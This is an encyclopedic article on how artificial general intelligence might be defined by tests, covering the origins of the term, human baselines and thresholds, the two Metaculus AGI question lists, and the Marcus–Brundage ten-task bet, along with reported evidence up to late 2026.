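# Operational Definitions of Artificial General Intelligence: Lists of Tests and Measured Comparisons with People

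## What it means to define AGI by a test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. A chess engine beats every human player but can do nothing else, whereas an AGI could also write a letter of complaint, learn an unfamiliar card game and plan a house move. Most people who use the term would roughly accept this definition, but they disagree about what a particular system would have to do to show that it qualifies.

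An operational definition is meant to settle that disagreement in advance by stating which observations or measurements decide whether the term applies. For example, two police officers may differ over whether a driver is "too drunk to drive", but a legal limit of 0.08 percent alcohol in the blood lets them decide by measurement. The limit does not capture everything people mean by drunk, and some drivers are dangerous below it, but anyone with the right device can check whether a driver has crossed it. Operational definitions of AGI similarly give up some of the term's original meaning to make it checkable, and much of the argument about them concerns how much of that meaning they keep.

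### Where the term came from

In 1997 Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. The paper was mainly about how tiny self-replicating machines might set off an arms race, with AI as a further factor. By advanced AGI Gubrud meant machines that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where a human mind would otherwise be needed. They had to be able to replace people in jobs such as running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

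The term reached AI research by a separate route a few years later, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls emailing friends for something better. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who now works at Google DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm, and said in a 2013 MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the phrase lacked "a certain pizazz". Neither of them knew of Gubrud's paper at the time. Goertzel dates the suggestion to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, dates it to 2001.

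The book came with its own definition, which Burnell and colleagues quote. An AGI has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solves varied problems in varied settings, and learns to solve problems it did not know about when its makers created it. This is a different idea from Gubrud's. A machine with an enormous fixed stock of skills might replace the whole staff of a factory, and so go a long way toward meeting Gubrud's description, without ever learning anything new. (Burnell and colleagues also quote Gubrud's sentence without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look broader than it was.)

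Goertzel never thought the term "artificial general intelligence" was precise. No real system is good at every kind of problem, so none is fully "general", and Legg had co-written a paper that collected more than 70 definitions of "intelligence". The term's meaning has since shifted further. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 Scientific American article, Musser distinguishes breadth of ability from level of ability. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, which learned to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, were general but barely articulate. Someone who cares mainly about breadth can therefore hold that AGI arrived years ago, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023. Others now use the term for something far above human ability.

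*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls the term "a constantly moving goalpost" because the criteria shift each time an AI system masters a task that people thought needed human intellect. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people and organizations trying to build AGI. It would be hard to show that this is true of every definition, but the suspicion is a reason to want one that outsiders can check.

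### From a sentence to a test

Defining AGI as an AI "as intelligent as a human" leaves open which tasks count, which people set the standard, what score is enough and how much help the system may have. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same system is AGI without either misreading the definition. One might call it AGI because it solves university mathematics problems, while the other might disagree because it cannot remember what a user told it last week.

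A system's result depends partly on which tasks are chosen. Hendrycks and colleagues test only mental abilities, leaving out motor skills and touch, so a system without a body could in principle get full marks. Burnell and colleagues include motor movements among the outputs that a general system might produce, so a chatbot that cannot move anything could do worse under their scheme.

A test that compares an AI with "a human" also needs a *human baseline*, which is the performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. An AI that looks brilliant at algebra compared with ordinary adults may look mediocre compared with mathematicians. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished high school or its equivalent, because real-world work draws on knowledge that people mostly develop by adulthood and through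 schooling. The people should get the same instructions and tools as the AI and answer in the same format.

Comparing a system's score with the baseline gives the share of the sample that the system outperforms. If it beats 620 people out of 1,000 on a reasoning test, it is at the 62nd percentile. Whether that is enough depends on the definition's *threshold*, the score or number of passes a system needs to count as AGI. This system would meet a reasoning threshold set at the human median, but not one set at the 99th percentile. A system just above the median on every ability would still score lower than nearly half the sample on each of them.

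Most proposals produce many scores and need a rule for combining them into one, such as taking the average or the lowest score. This rule, called the *aggregation*, can matter as much as the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on ten abilities worth ten points each. It got all ten points for mathematics, none for storing new long-term memories, and 57 in total. Its overall score would have been zero if they had used the lowest score instead of the sum.

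GPT-5's results also show *jaggedness*, meaning that it is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. An adult who has mastered calculus can nearly always retell the plot of a film seen yesterday, so it is fairly safe to infer one ability from the other in people, but not in AI systems. The total score doesn't show this unevenness. A system that earned five or six points in every area could also reach 57, and it would be very different to work with.

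The easiest choice to overlook is how much help the system gets. A model by itself turns an input into an output. The *harness* is the software around it that gives it memory, tools and a way to act during a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives results for GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model behind the September 2026 claims that AGI had arrived, on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. The model scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent in one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. If a definition required a score of, say, 90 percent, the same model would fail with the first harness and pass with the second.

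Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and the model alone would perform differently from the finished product. They admit that this is awkward, since it resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

### Lists of skills and comparisons with people

Proposals for defining AGI make these choices in two main ways. A *skill list* is a fixed set of pass-or-fail tests, with a rule for how many a system must pass. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, named ten tasks and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Using such a list doesn't require measuring how people perform. Its makers decide which feats a capable or exceptional person could manage when they write the list.

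A *human comparison* is a number that places a system relative to the measured or described performance of people. It can also be a *cognitive profile*, a set of scores with one for each mental ability. Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and machines the same tasks and reporting where the machine falls in the human range on each of ten abilities. The result shows how far a system has to go on each ability, but someone must set a threshold to turn it into a yes-or-no answer.

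Some proposals set a human standard but test for it with a list of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues start from a "well-educated adult" and compile a long list of tasks that such a person could do, with points for each. A score of 100 percent means AGI. A tester can apply the list without recruiting volunteers. Burnell and colleagues cite this proposal among existing efforts that, in their view, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

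### When a score misleads

A definition can specify all of these choices and still give the wrong answer if its tests are poor. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. A logic puzzle presented as a cluttered diagram tests eyesight as well as logic, so a low score may reflect a weakness in either. Format alone can raise or lower scores, for people as well as machines, so Burnell and colleagues want several tasks for each ability, including both multiple-choice and open questions, and both text and images.

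Another problem is *contamination*, the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a system's training data. A model trained on a web page that contains the answer to a riddle can repeat the answer without solving the riddle. The usual remedy is to keep the questions private. Burnell and colleagues think existing tests are not reliable enough, partly because many of the good ones are fully public. But outsiders cannot inspect private questions, so the same researchers ask for an independent party to audit both the tasks and the results.

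A test can also reach *saturation*, the point at which systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which leaves a better model almost no room to score higher. ARC Prize, the organization behind ARC-AGI-3, explicitly warns that saturating the test does not prove that a system is AGI.

Luck also affects the results, because an AI system may answer the same question differently each time. Burnell and colleagues note that results can vary widely on long tasks with many steps. This variation widens the error bars on a profile, but it can be a more serious problem for a list. If a list requires eight passes, a system that passes eight tasks on Monday and seven on Tuesday meets the definition only on Monday, unless the rules fix how many attempts count.

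### Who needs the question settled

Researchers need a definition of AGI to know whether they are making progress toward it. Without one, Burnell and colleagues argue, people underestimate or overhype the tools they already have. AGI Society states that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". It examined the September 2026 statements by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and found that neither had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The statements may still be true, but there is no definite standard to check them against.

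Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be scored until someone writes *resolution criteria*, the rules for settling a forecasting question. One forecaster may say 2030 and another 2045 only because they have different rules in mind, even though they expect AI to develop in the same way.

Companies have also used the term in business deals. *The Man Who Invented AGI*, a WIRED article of October 2025 excerpted on the site Briefly, describes a deal between OpenAI and Microsoft that hinged on what happens if OpenAI achieves AGI. When rights or money depend on that event, each side has a stake in the wording, and vague wording can lead to a lawsuit.

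*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a bill before the US Congress that would outlaw AI able to match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The bill's term is "superintelligence", but matching people across a broad range is close to many definitions of AGI. The summary names no tasks, comparison group or score. Without a test, a developer could not easily tell whether the bill banned a product. Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) contends that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban.

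The White House has used an even looser definition. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the meantime, it applied the new name to everything that the US Code already counts as AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). That definition has no ability threshold, and an email spam filter would seem to meet it. California's governor told state agencies to keep using the old term. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve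 the new one for models that are close to "the high bar of super intelligence" or have reached it, which would require defining that bar.

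## The two Metaculus lists of tests

Metaculus is a website whose members forecast future events and receive scores for accuracy. Anyone who writes a question there must also write its resolution criteria, and in 2020 two members did this for AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), posted in January, sets four tests for a fairly modest kind of AGI. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), posted in August, sets four harder ones. Both lists use the strictest aggregation rule, which requires a single system to pass all four tests.

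The lists use different human standards. Anthony chose tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete, whereas Barnett's tests only have to be possible for "at least some humans".

### The tests for weakly general AI

Anthony's list requires a system to reliably pass a **Turing test** "of the type that would win the Loebner ...". In a Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest that offered a silver award to the first program that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation, and a larger award of $100,000 for a program that could also handle images and sound. No program ever won either award. The contest ran without judges in 2019 and then ended, according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong.

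Nobody can enter the contest now, so someone has to decide what counts as an equivalent test, and the choice of judges matters most. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* describes how the organizers of the first contest recruited ten judges through a newspaper job advertisement and picked people with no special expertise in computer science. Metaculus administrators noticed that judges in old transcripts had asked the chatbots trick questions about language, and they interpreted the silver standard more strictly, as an adversarial test by reasonably well-informed judges. An adversarial judge tries to expose the machine, for example by proposing a board game over text, which GPT-4 played badly.

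UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes the best evidence, an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes, then picked the human. If judges couldn't tell the difference, they would pick the AI about half the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when its instructions told it to play an introverted young person steeped in internet culture, and 36 percent of the time without that character. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a repeat with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute chats, in which judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time.

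These judges were students and paid online participants, so the results don't show how well-informed judges would do. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute experiment. The original human judges had been right about 55 percent of the time on these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, was right 89 percent of the time, so the conversations contained signs that people had missed.

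A human expert might not spot them either. GPTZero looks for statistical patterns in wording, and its accuracy held up when the AI played a character. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that can judge what the speakers mean, was right 96 percent of the time when the AI played no character and only 59 percent when it did. However, a human expert in a live test could ask new questions, which a program reading a finished transcript cannot do. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 have a good claim to have passed if ordinary judges are enough, but under the administrators' reading, the test still looks unmet.

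**Winograd schemas.** A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to resolve. In "The piano would not go through the door because it was too narrow", the word "it" means the door. If "narrow" is replaced with "wide", "it" means the piano. The system must score at least 90 percent on a robust set of such questions.

Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* and Smith's *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (2026) both report that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted this test as passed in an early 2026 tally. He credited the pass to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. That seems generous, since OpenAI's published scores for GPT-3 were just under 90 percent on the original schemas and below 80 percent on WinoGrande, a larger and harder set. Far stronger models have come out since, so some system has very probably passed, even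 if GPT-3 did not.

**SAT mathematics.** The SAT is an exam for applicants to American colleges. The system must match a student at the 75th percentile on the full mathematics section of an SAT from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 that meant a score of 600 out of 800. The system must work from images of the pages, and its training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams, though it may include other mathematics.

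Mollick credited GPT-4 with passing this test, and Blockchain News notes that OpenAI's documentation lists scores near or above the threshold. The score is no longer in serious doubt because, according to AGI Society, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra got 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of far harder mathematics problems.

The limit on training data is the main obstacle. Old SAT papers and practice exams are all over the web, so the training data for a model trained on much of the web probably includes more than nine exams. Developers rarely disclose their training data in enough detail for anyone to check. Anthony's rule is a sensible guard against contamination, but improving a model's mathematics doesn't help meet it. Someone would have to train a model with the exams removed and let outsiders confirm that they were.

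**Montezuma's Revenge** is an Atari game from the 1980s in which an explorer hunts for treasure through rooms full of traps. The system has to learn the game from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. The game is hard for programs that learn by trial and error, because a player must make many correct moves in a row before scoring any points. Specialized programs reached all 24 rooms years ago, but only after far more than 100 hours of play, so the time limit makes this a test of how quickly a system learns.

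This was the only test left in Mollick's tally. Current models may well be able to pass it. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, which also requires a player to work out an unfamiliar environment. But no developer appears to have published a run on this game itself that meets Anthony's conditions. It is also unclear how the limit applies to a language model, which may have read maps and walkthroughs of all 24 rooms before it starts to play.

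*On the Loebner Silver Prize* argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four because it was the only one with an opponent. A commenter in the forum thread *Is weakly general AI already possible* found the other three relatively easy, but liked the idea that a system built for text might fall short only because it couldn't play the Atari game. By Mollick's count, that is roughly what has happened, with the game as the last test left.

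### The tests for general AI

Barnett's version of the Turing test lasts two hours and lets participants send text, images and audio. Judges are instructed to ask interesting and difficult questions that favor the human participants, and to unmask the machine. The format is closer to that of the Loebner Prize's $100,000 award than to that of its silver award.

The rule requires the system to pass "reliably" but states no pass mark, and it accepts a single demonstration if Metaculus administrators think the test was well designed. A separate Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), sets a pass mark by requiring at least half the judges to rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. This bar is lower than it sounds, since the AI only has to beat the least convincing people, but the question was still open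 in October 2025. The fifteen-minute chats that Jones and Bergen ran were an eighth as long as Barnett requires and used only text, so they don't come close to meeting the requirements of his test.

**Building a model car.** The system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. It may use any robotic parts it needs but must work autonomously. This is the only test on either list that requires physical skill, so a system that is only software cannot pass it. The only standard for the finished car is that it be assembled "satisfactorily", so it is unclear whether a car with a loose wheel would pass. No developer appears to have announced a successful build by late 2026.

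The third test measures knowledge with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that range from elementary mathematics to law. MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, also led the 2025 proposal that scored GPT-5 on ten abilities. Barnett's threshold has changed. An older version of the question, copied on the forecasting site Manifold as *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires 90 percent on average and at least 75 percent in every subject. A March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the 90 percent average.

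Removing the minimum score for each subject makes a large difference for a system whose scores vary widely between subjects. A system that scored 99 percent in 50 subjects and 60 percent in the other seven would average 94 percent, so it would pass under the newer text but fail under the older one. The roughly 1,800 people who had made forecasts on the question by March 2026 were therefore not all forecasting the same event.

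The average is no longer much of an obstacle, since OpenAI reported about 92 percent for its o1 model in 2024. The minimum is harder to meet, partly because some MMLU questions have a wrong answer in the official key and others have no single right answer. If 6 percent of the keyed answers were wrong, a system that knew every correct answer would score 94 percent. If the errors in one subject reached 30 percent, the same system would score 70 percent there and fail the older version of the test, while a system that had memorized the key, errors included, would pass.

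**A test of programming.** APPS is a set of programming problems that a computer can mark by running the submitted code. Barnett's list uses the "interview-level" problems, which resemble those that companies give to job applicants. The system has to solve at least 90 percent of them, generating only one program for each.

Developers have mostly moved on from APPS to newer coding tests, so it is hard to name a system that has passed. For example, the results that AGI Society highlights for GPT-6 Astra include 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but nothing on APPS. A current model could probably reach 90 percent if the problems and their automatic checks are sound, but Barnett's criteria require a score, and developers have little reason to run a saturated or outdated test.

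### The demand for one system

Both lists require a "unified" system. In Barnett's list, this means the system should be able to describe its reasoning on a knowledge question, or report its progress and identify parts while it builds the car. Anthony's list has a similar clause about SAT problems and video games. The requirement is meant to exclude a collection of specialist programs that together can pass all the tests, such as a chatbot tied to a separate Atari player.

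Mollick's tally doesn't meet this requirement because it credits different models with different tests: GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. This may not matter for the last two, since newer models can generally answer the exam questions that older ones could. But a newer model may not imitate a person as well, because that depends on how its developer trained it to talk and on the instructions it gets. AGI Society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models in its entry for GPT-6 Astra on Turing's test, and it warns against crediting one system with what another has done.

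The line between one system and several has also become harder to draw since 2020. Suppose a language model reads the car instructions and sends commands to a separate program that moves the robot's fingers. The language model could easily identify the part in the robot's hand and the next step. That would seem to satisfy Barnett's examples, even though neither program could build the car alone.

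### Why neither question has resolved

In the second half of 2026, Metaculus still listed both questions as open, with median forecasts of 2027 for the weaker system and 2030 for the stronger. The same page marked other questions as resolved, including one on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI.

One reason is that nobody gains much from running the exact tests. A company that wants to impress customers will not usually spend money on testing its AI with a 1980s video game or a model Ferrari. Tests can also disappear. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) ended with the result "Ambiguous". Even a narrower question about one exam, Metaculus' *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT*, had closed but was still unresolved in late 2024.

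Barnett's question can also resolve without a full demonstration, either through a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers that it could meet the criteria or through a majority vote of Barnett and two AI experts he chooses. A general announcement that AGI has arrived would not count as such a statement. When Greg Brockman of OpenAI said of AGI in September 2026 that "I do think we're there", he was not specifically claiming that GPT-6 Astra can assemble a model car.

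Developers commonly train chatbots to admit that they are AI, which creates a separate problem for the Turing tests. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge et al., 2026) tested how often models do so when a user asks directly. The rates were often high under ordinary instructions, substantially lower when the model was playing a role, and almost zero when its instructions forbade disclosure. A judge could therefore identify an ordinary chatbot by asking whether it is an AI, or by making a request that its developer has trained it to refuse. Most models can hide that they are AI if told to, but for one to pass, someone has to set it up deliberately to impersonate a person.

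Developers have good reasons not to do this for the public. Gausen and colleagues want developers to build disclosure into the models, and point out that the EU's AI Act and California's BOT Act require AI systems to identify themselves. Jones calls the Turing test "a game about lying for the models", according to UC San Diego. If AGI requires passing this test, a developer that makes its chatbot more reliably honest about being an AI moves it further from AGI.

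### Could a system pass and still not be general?

Conversely, a system might pass every test and still fall well short of what people mean by AGI. The Turing test has the weakest construct validity of the eight tests. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, judges picked ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that rearranges the user's own words, as the human 23 percent of the time, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, 21 percent of the time. According to Dolan, judges tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", which differs from intelligence.

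Most of the other tests consist of short problems with clear answers. A system could pass them all and be unable to manage a building project for six months, keep track of what its colleagues had agreed, or notice that it was working on the wrong problem. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is about whether the system that settles Barnett's question will really deserve the name. Its creator had a related worry, that a "rigid model" unable to develop new abilities for itself might count. Traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76 percent, although the market was tiny and resolves according to its creator's judgment.

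Defenders of the lists answer that the tests work as a sample. A system that can hold a two-hour conversation, build a car from instructions, answer questions in 57 subjects and write programs can presumably do many other things. This inference is reasonable if the system's developers never had the list in mind, but much weaker if they trained it to pass. Apart from the limit on SAT exams, the published criteria do little to stop a company from training a robot to build that particular Ferrari, and the robot might be no better than before at assembling a bookcase.

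The lists can also exclude systems that many people would call AGI. An AI that could do nearly all office work would fail Barnett's list if it could not control a robot hand well enough to fit a small plastic wheel, and it would fail both lists if it always admitted to being a machine.

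## Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks and the single-task tests before them

The Metaculus lists achieve breadth by combining four unrelated tests. Some older proposals instead use a single feat or role that seems to need many abilities at once. AGI Society names three in its review of ways to test for general intelligence: the coffee test, the robot student test and the employment test.

### Coffee, a degree and a job

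Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested the coffee test in 2007. A machine has to go into an average American home and work out how to make a cup of coffee. It must find the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug, add water and press the right buttons. Wozniak gave this as an example of a task that people find trivial but computers could not do, because it draws on years of everyday experience.

The coffee test is a test of general ability because the kitchen is unfamiliar. A robot could rehearse every movement in a kitchen it knew, so a company's video of its robot making coffee in its own laboratory wouldn't count. Marcus predicted that in 2026 home robots such as Tesla's Optimus would be "all demo and very little product", according to Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*. Failure is hard to interpret, because a robot might know what to do and still drop the mug.

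In 2012 Ben Goertzel proposed the robot student test, in which a robot enrolls at a university, takes classes as human students do and earns a degree. Goertzel would accept this as proof that its makers had created human-level AGI. The test fits his definition of AGI, which stresses learning to solve problems that a system's makers did not prepare it for. But a language model trained on all the textbooks could graduate without learning anything from its classes.

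The Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably, so the test can track progress long before any machine passes. He hoped that researchers would raise that fraction by building systems that can be taught a job, as people can. The fraction alone wouldn't show whether they had done so, because a collection of separate programs, one for each job, would score just as well.

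### From the kitchen to the bet

Marcus's tasks partly grew out of the coffee test. In 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus replied with five things he thought AI would still be unable to do by then, including working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered Musk a bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Two years later Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* describes how Marcus challenged him again and an investor offered to raise the stake. Musk had still not accepted when Marcus wrote *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*.

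Brundage did accept a bet. He had worked at OpenAI for six years, left in October 2024 and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out the terms on 30 December 2024. They took the tasks from Marcus's earlier lists but left out cooking and everything else that involves physical action, partly so that the result would not depend on advances in hardware. An AI system would have to:

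1. Watch a new mainstream film without reading reviews, follow the plot twists and know when to laugh. It must also summarize the film without spoilers or invented events, and answer questions about the characters, their conflicts and their motives.
2. Read new mainstream novels, again without reviews, and reliably answer similar questions, including about things that the text only implies but an ordinary reader would understand.
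3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as long and as good as New York Times obituaries, without obvious made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in the world of that game.
5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking with a non-expert user. Gluing together existing libraries doesn't count.
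7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays on the same condition.
9. Make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries", also on that condition.
10. Take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them from ordinary language into a symbolic form that a computer can verify.

Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks are ones ordinary adults might be expected to do, two are expert-level, and four are at the limits of what the most proficient humans can do. They don't say which tasks belong to which group, but the order of the list suggests that the briefs and the code are the expert tasks and the last four are the hardest.

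### The terms

If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can do fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Someone who took Brundage's side purely for money would need about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even. But both men have promised to donate their own amounts whoever wins, so the winner's prize is choosing where all $22,000 goes. They also warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

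A panel of judges approved by both men will decide the bet and may take months to do so. The judges can count a task even if nobody has tried it, as long as AI could have done it by the deadline with modest resources. Marcus and Brundage suggest about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task. The Metaculus questions have stayed open because no company has much reason to run the tests, a problem this rule avoids. But the judges may have to estimate whether AI could have done a task that nobody tried.

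Several AI systems can divide the ten tasks among them, which the Metaculus lists don't allow, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify. Developers can tailor a system to a task to some degree, on the grounds that people also need to have seen films before they can write great screenplays.

When Metaculus' question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* had 54 forecasters, they gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. Forecasts on related questions gave a 99 percent chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90 percent chance that it would convert arbitrary proofs. Forecasters apparently expected AI to complete at least some of the tasks, but not eight of them by the end of 2027.

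### Tasks that a computer can mostly check

**Proofs** are the easiest to check because software can verify every step of a formal proof, though a person still has to confirm that the formal theorem means the same as the one in the paper. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original task, and Marcus and Brundage softened it. The judges would test a system on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, choosing proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries or reachable with limited extra reading. The system must get all 20 right, and one that succeeded on 95 percent of papers would have only about a 36 percent chance of doing so.

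The evidence from 2026 is strong. In September, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society, OpenAI says that an internal model generated the proof and that GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified it. In 2025, Litt bet that AI would not be able, within five years, to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* at $100,000 or less each. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026. Neither result is the 20-paper test, but that test may now be the most achievable of the four hardest tasks.

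**Code** is harder to judge than it looks because the result depends on how reliable the AI must be. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that, by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on software jobs that would take a person years or even decades, if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. At 90 percent reliability, the predicted limit was more like hours or days of human work. Marcus and Brundage ask for reliable success at writing 10,000 lines, which can easily take a programmer months and so falls between those two limits.

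They also ask for code without bugs. A program can pass automatic tests and still have bugs, and few human programmers could promise 10,000 lines without one. Checking is even harder when the user isn't an expert, because they may not notice that the program does the wrong thing.

Video games record a player's progress, but someone must decide what counts as mastering the basics. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave AI about an 80 percent chance of meeting one possible standard by the end of the year: playing Pokémon or a similarly difficult game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special training and only a generic harness.

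The test results are mixed. GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in the more favorable harness, and that test's unfamiliar puzzle worlds are close to what the task requires. But in July, two months before Astra's release, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI struggled to learn from experience on EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game. Learning "almost any" new game would require both solving unfamiliar puzzles and learning from experience, and ordinary video games often demand quick reactions too.

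### Tasks that need human judges

Judges could test the film and novel tasks with ordinary viewers and readers. They would have to use works released after the system's training ended, so that it could not have trained on reviews or plot summaries of them. They might test whether a system knows when to laugh by comparing the moments it picks with those when a recorded cinema audience laughs. AI is probably closest to passing the novel task, and Taylor judged at the end of 2025 that it could "perhaps" do so.

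The obituary and legal brief tasks each combine a requirement that can be checked with one that takes judgment. A clerk can look up every case in a brief, but a lawyer has to judge whether the argument is persuasive. The ban on invented cases addresses a failure that has occurred in practice. In 2023 a New York court fined two lawyers who had filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Marcus and Brundage don't specify an acceptable error rate, so it is unclear whether a system that wrote 99 sound briefs and invented a case in the hundredth would pass, though it would be very useful.

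Judgments of books and screenplays depend almost entirely on taste. Even prize juries disagree about which books deserve to win, and judges who know that a machine wrote a novel may read it differently. A fair test might mix AI manuscripts with those of recent human finalists and hide the authors' names. The organizers would also have to establish how much a human editor had helped, since choosing the best of 500 drafts is arguably a large contribution. Little public evidence from 2026 shows whether AI could pass such a test. Marcus expected GPT-6 Astra to perform best where answers can be verified, which would make prize-level writing one of its weaker areas.

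### A discovery may take years to recognize

Nobel committees often wait decades to see whether a discovery holds up and changes its field, but the judges of this bet would have only months. They also couldn't rule on what AI could have done, as they might with a video game no system had tried, because the only convincing evidence that a system can make a great discovery is that it has made one.

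The Navier–Stokes proof shows how hard the decision could be. In 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make only "very small discoveries" in 2026, according to Taylor, and solving the Navier–Stokes problem would be a far larger one. But there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the judges would have to decide whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery. They might also say that solving a famous problem is a lesser achievement than shifting a paradigm. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, made a similar distinction in 2025. His benchmark for AGI was whether a system could invent its own hypotheses, as Einstein did with relativity, and not only prove existing ones. He thought a system that could do this was three to five years away.

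### Where the bet stands

Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of the year, and said he wouldn't be shocked if no system reliably solved any. Taylor graded the prediction correct. On 3 September 2026, the day GPT-6 Astra's ARC results came out, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten. He called the post very tentative.

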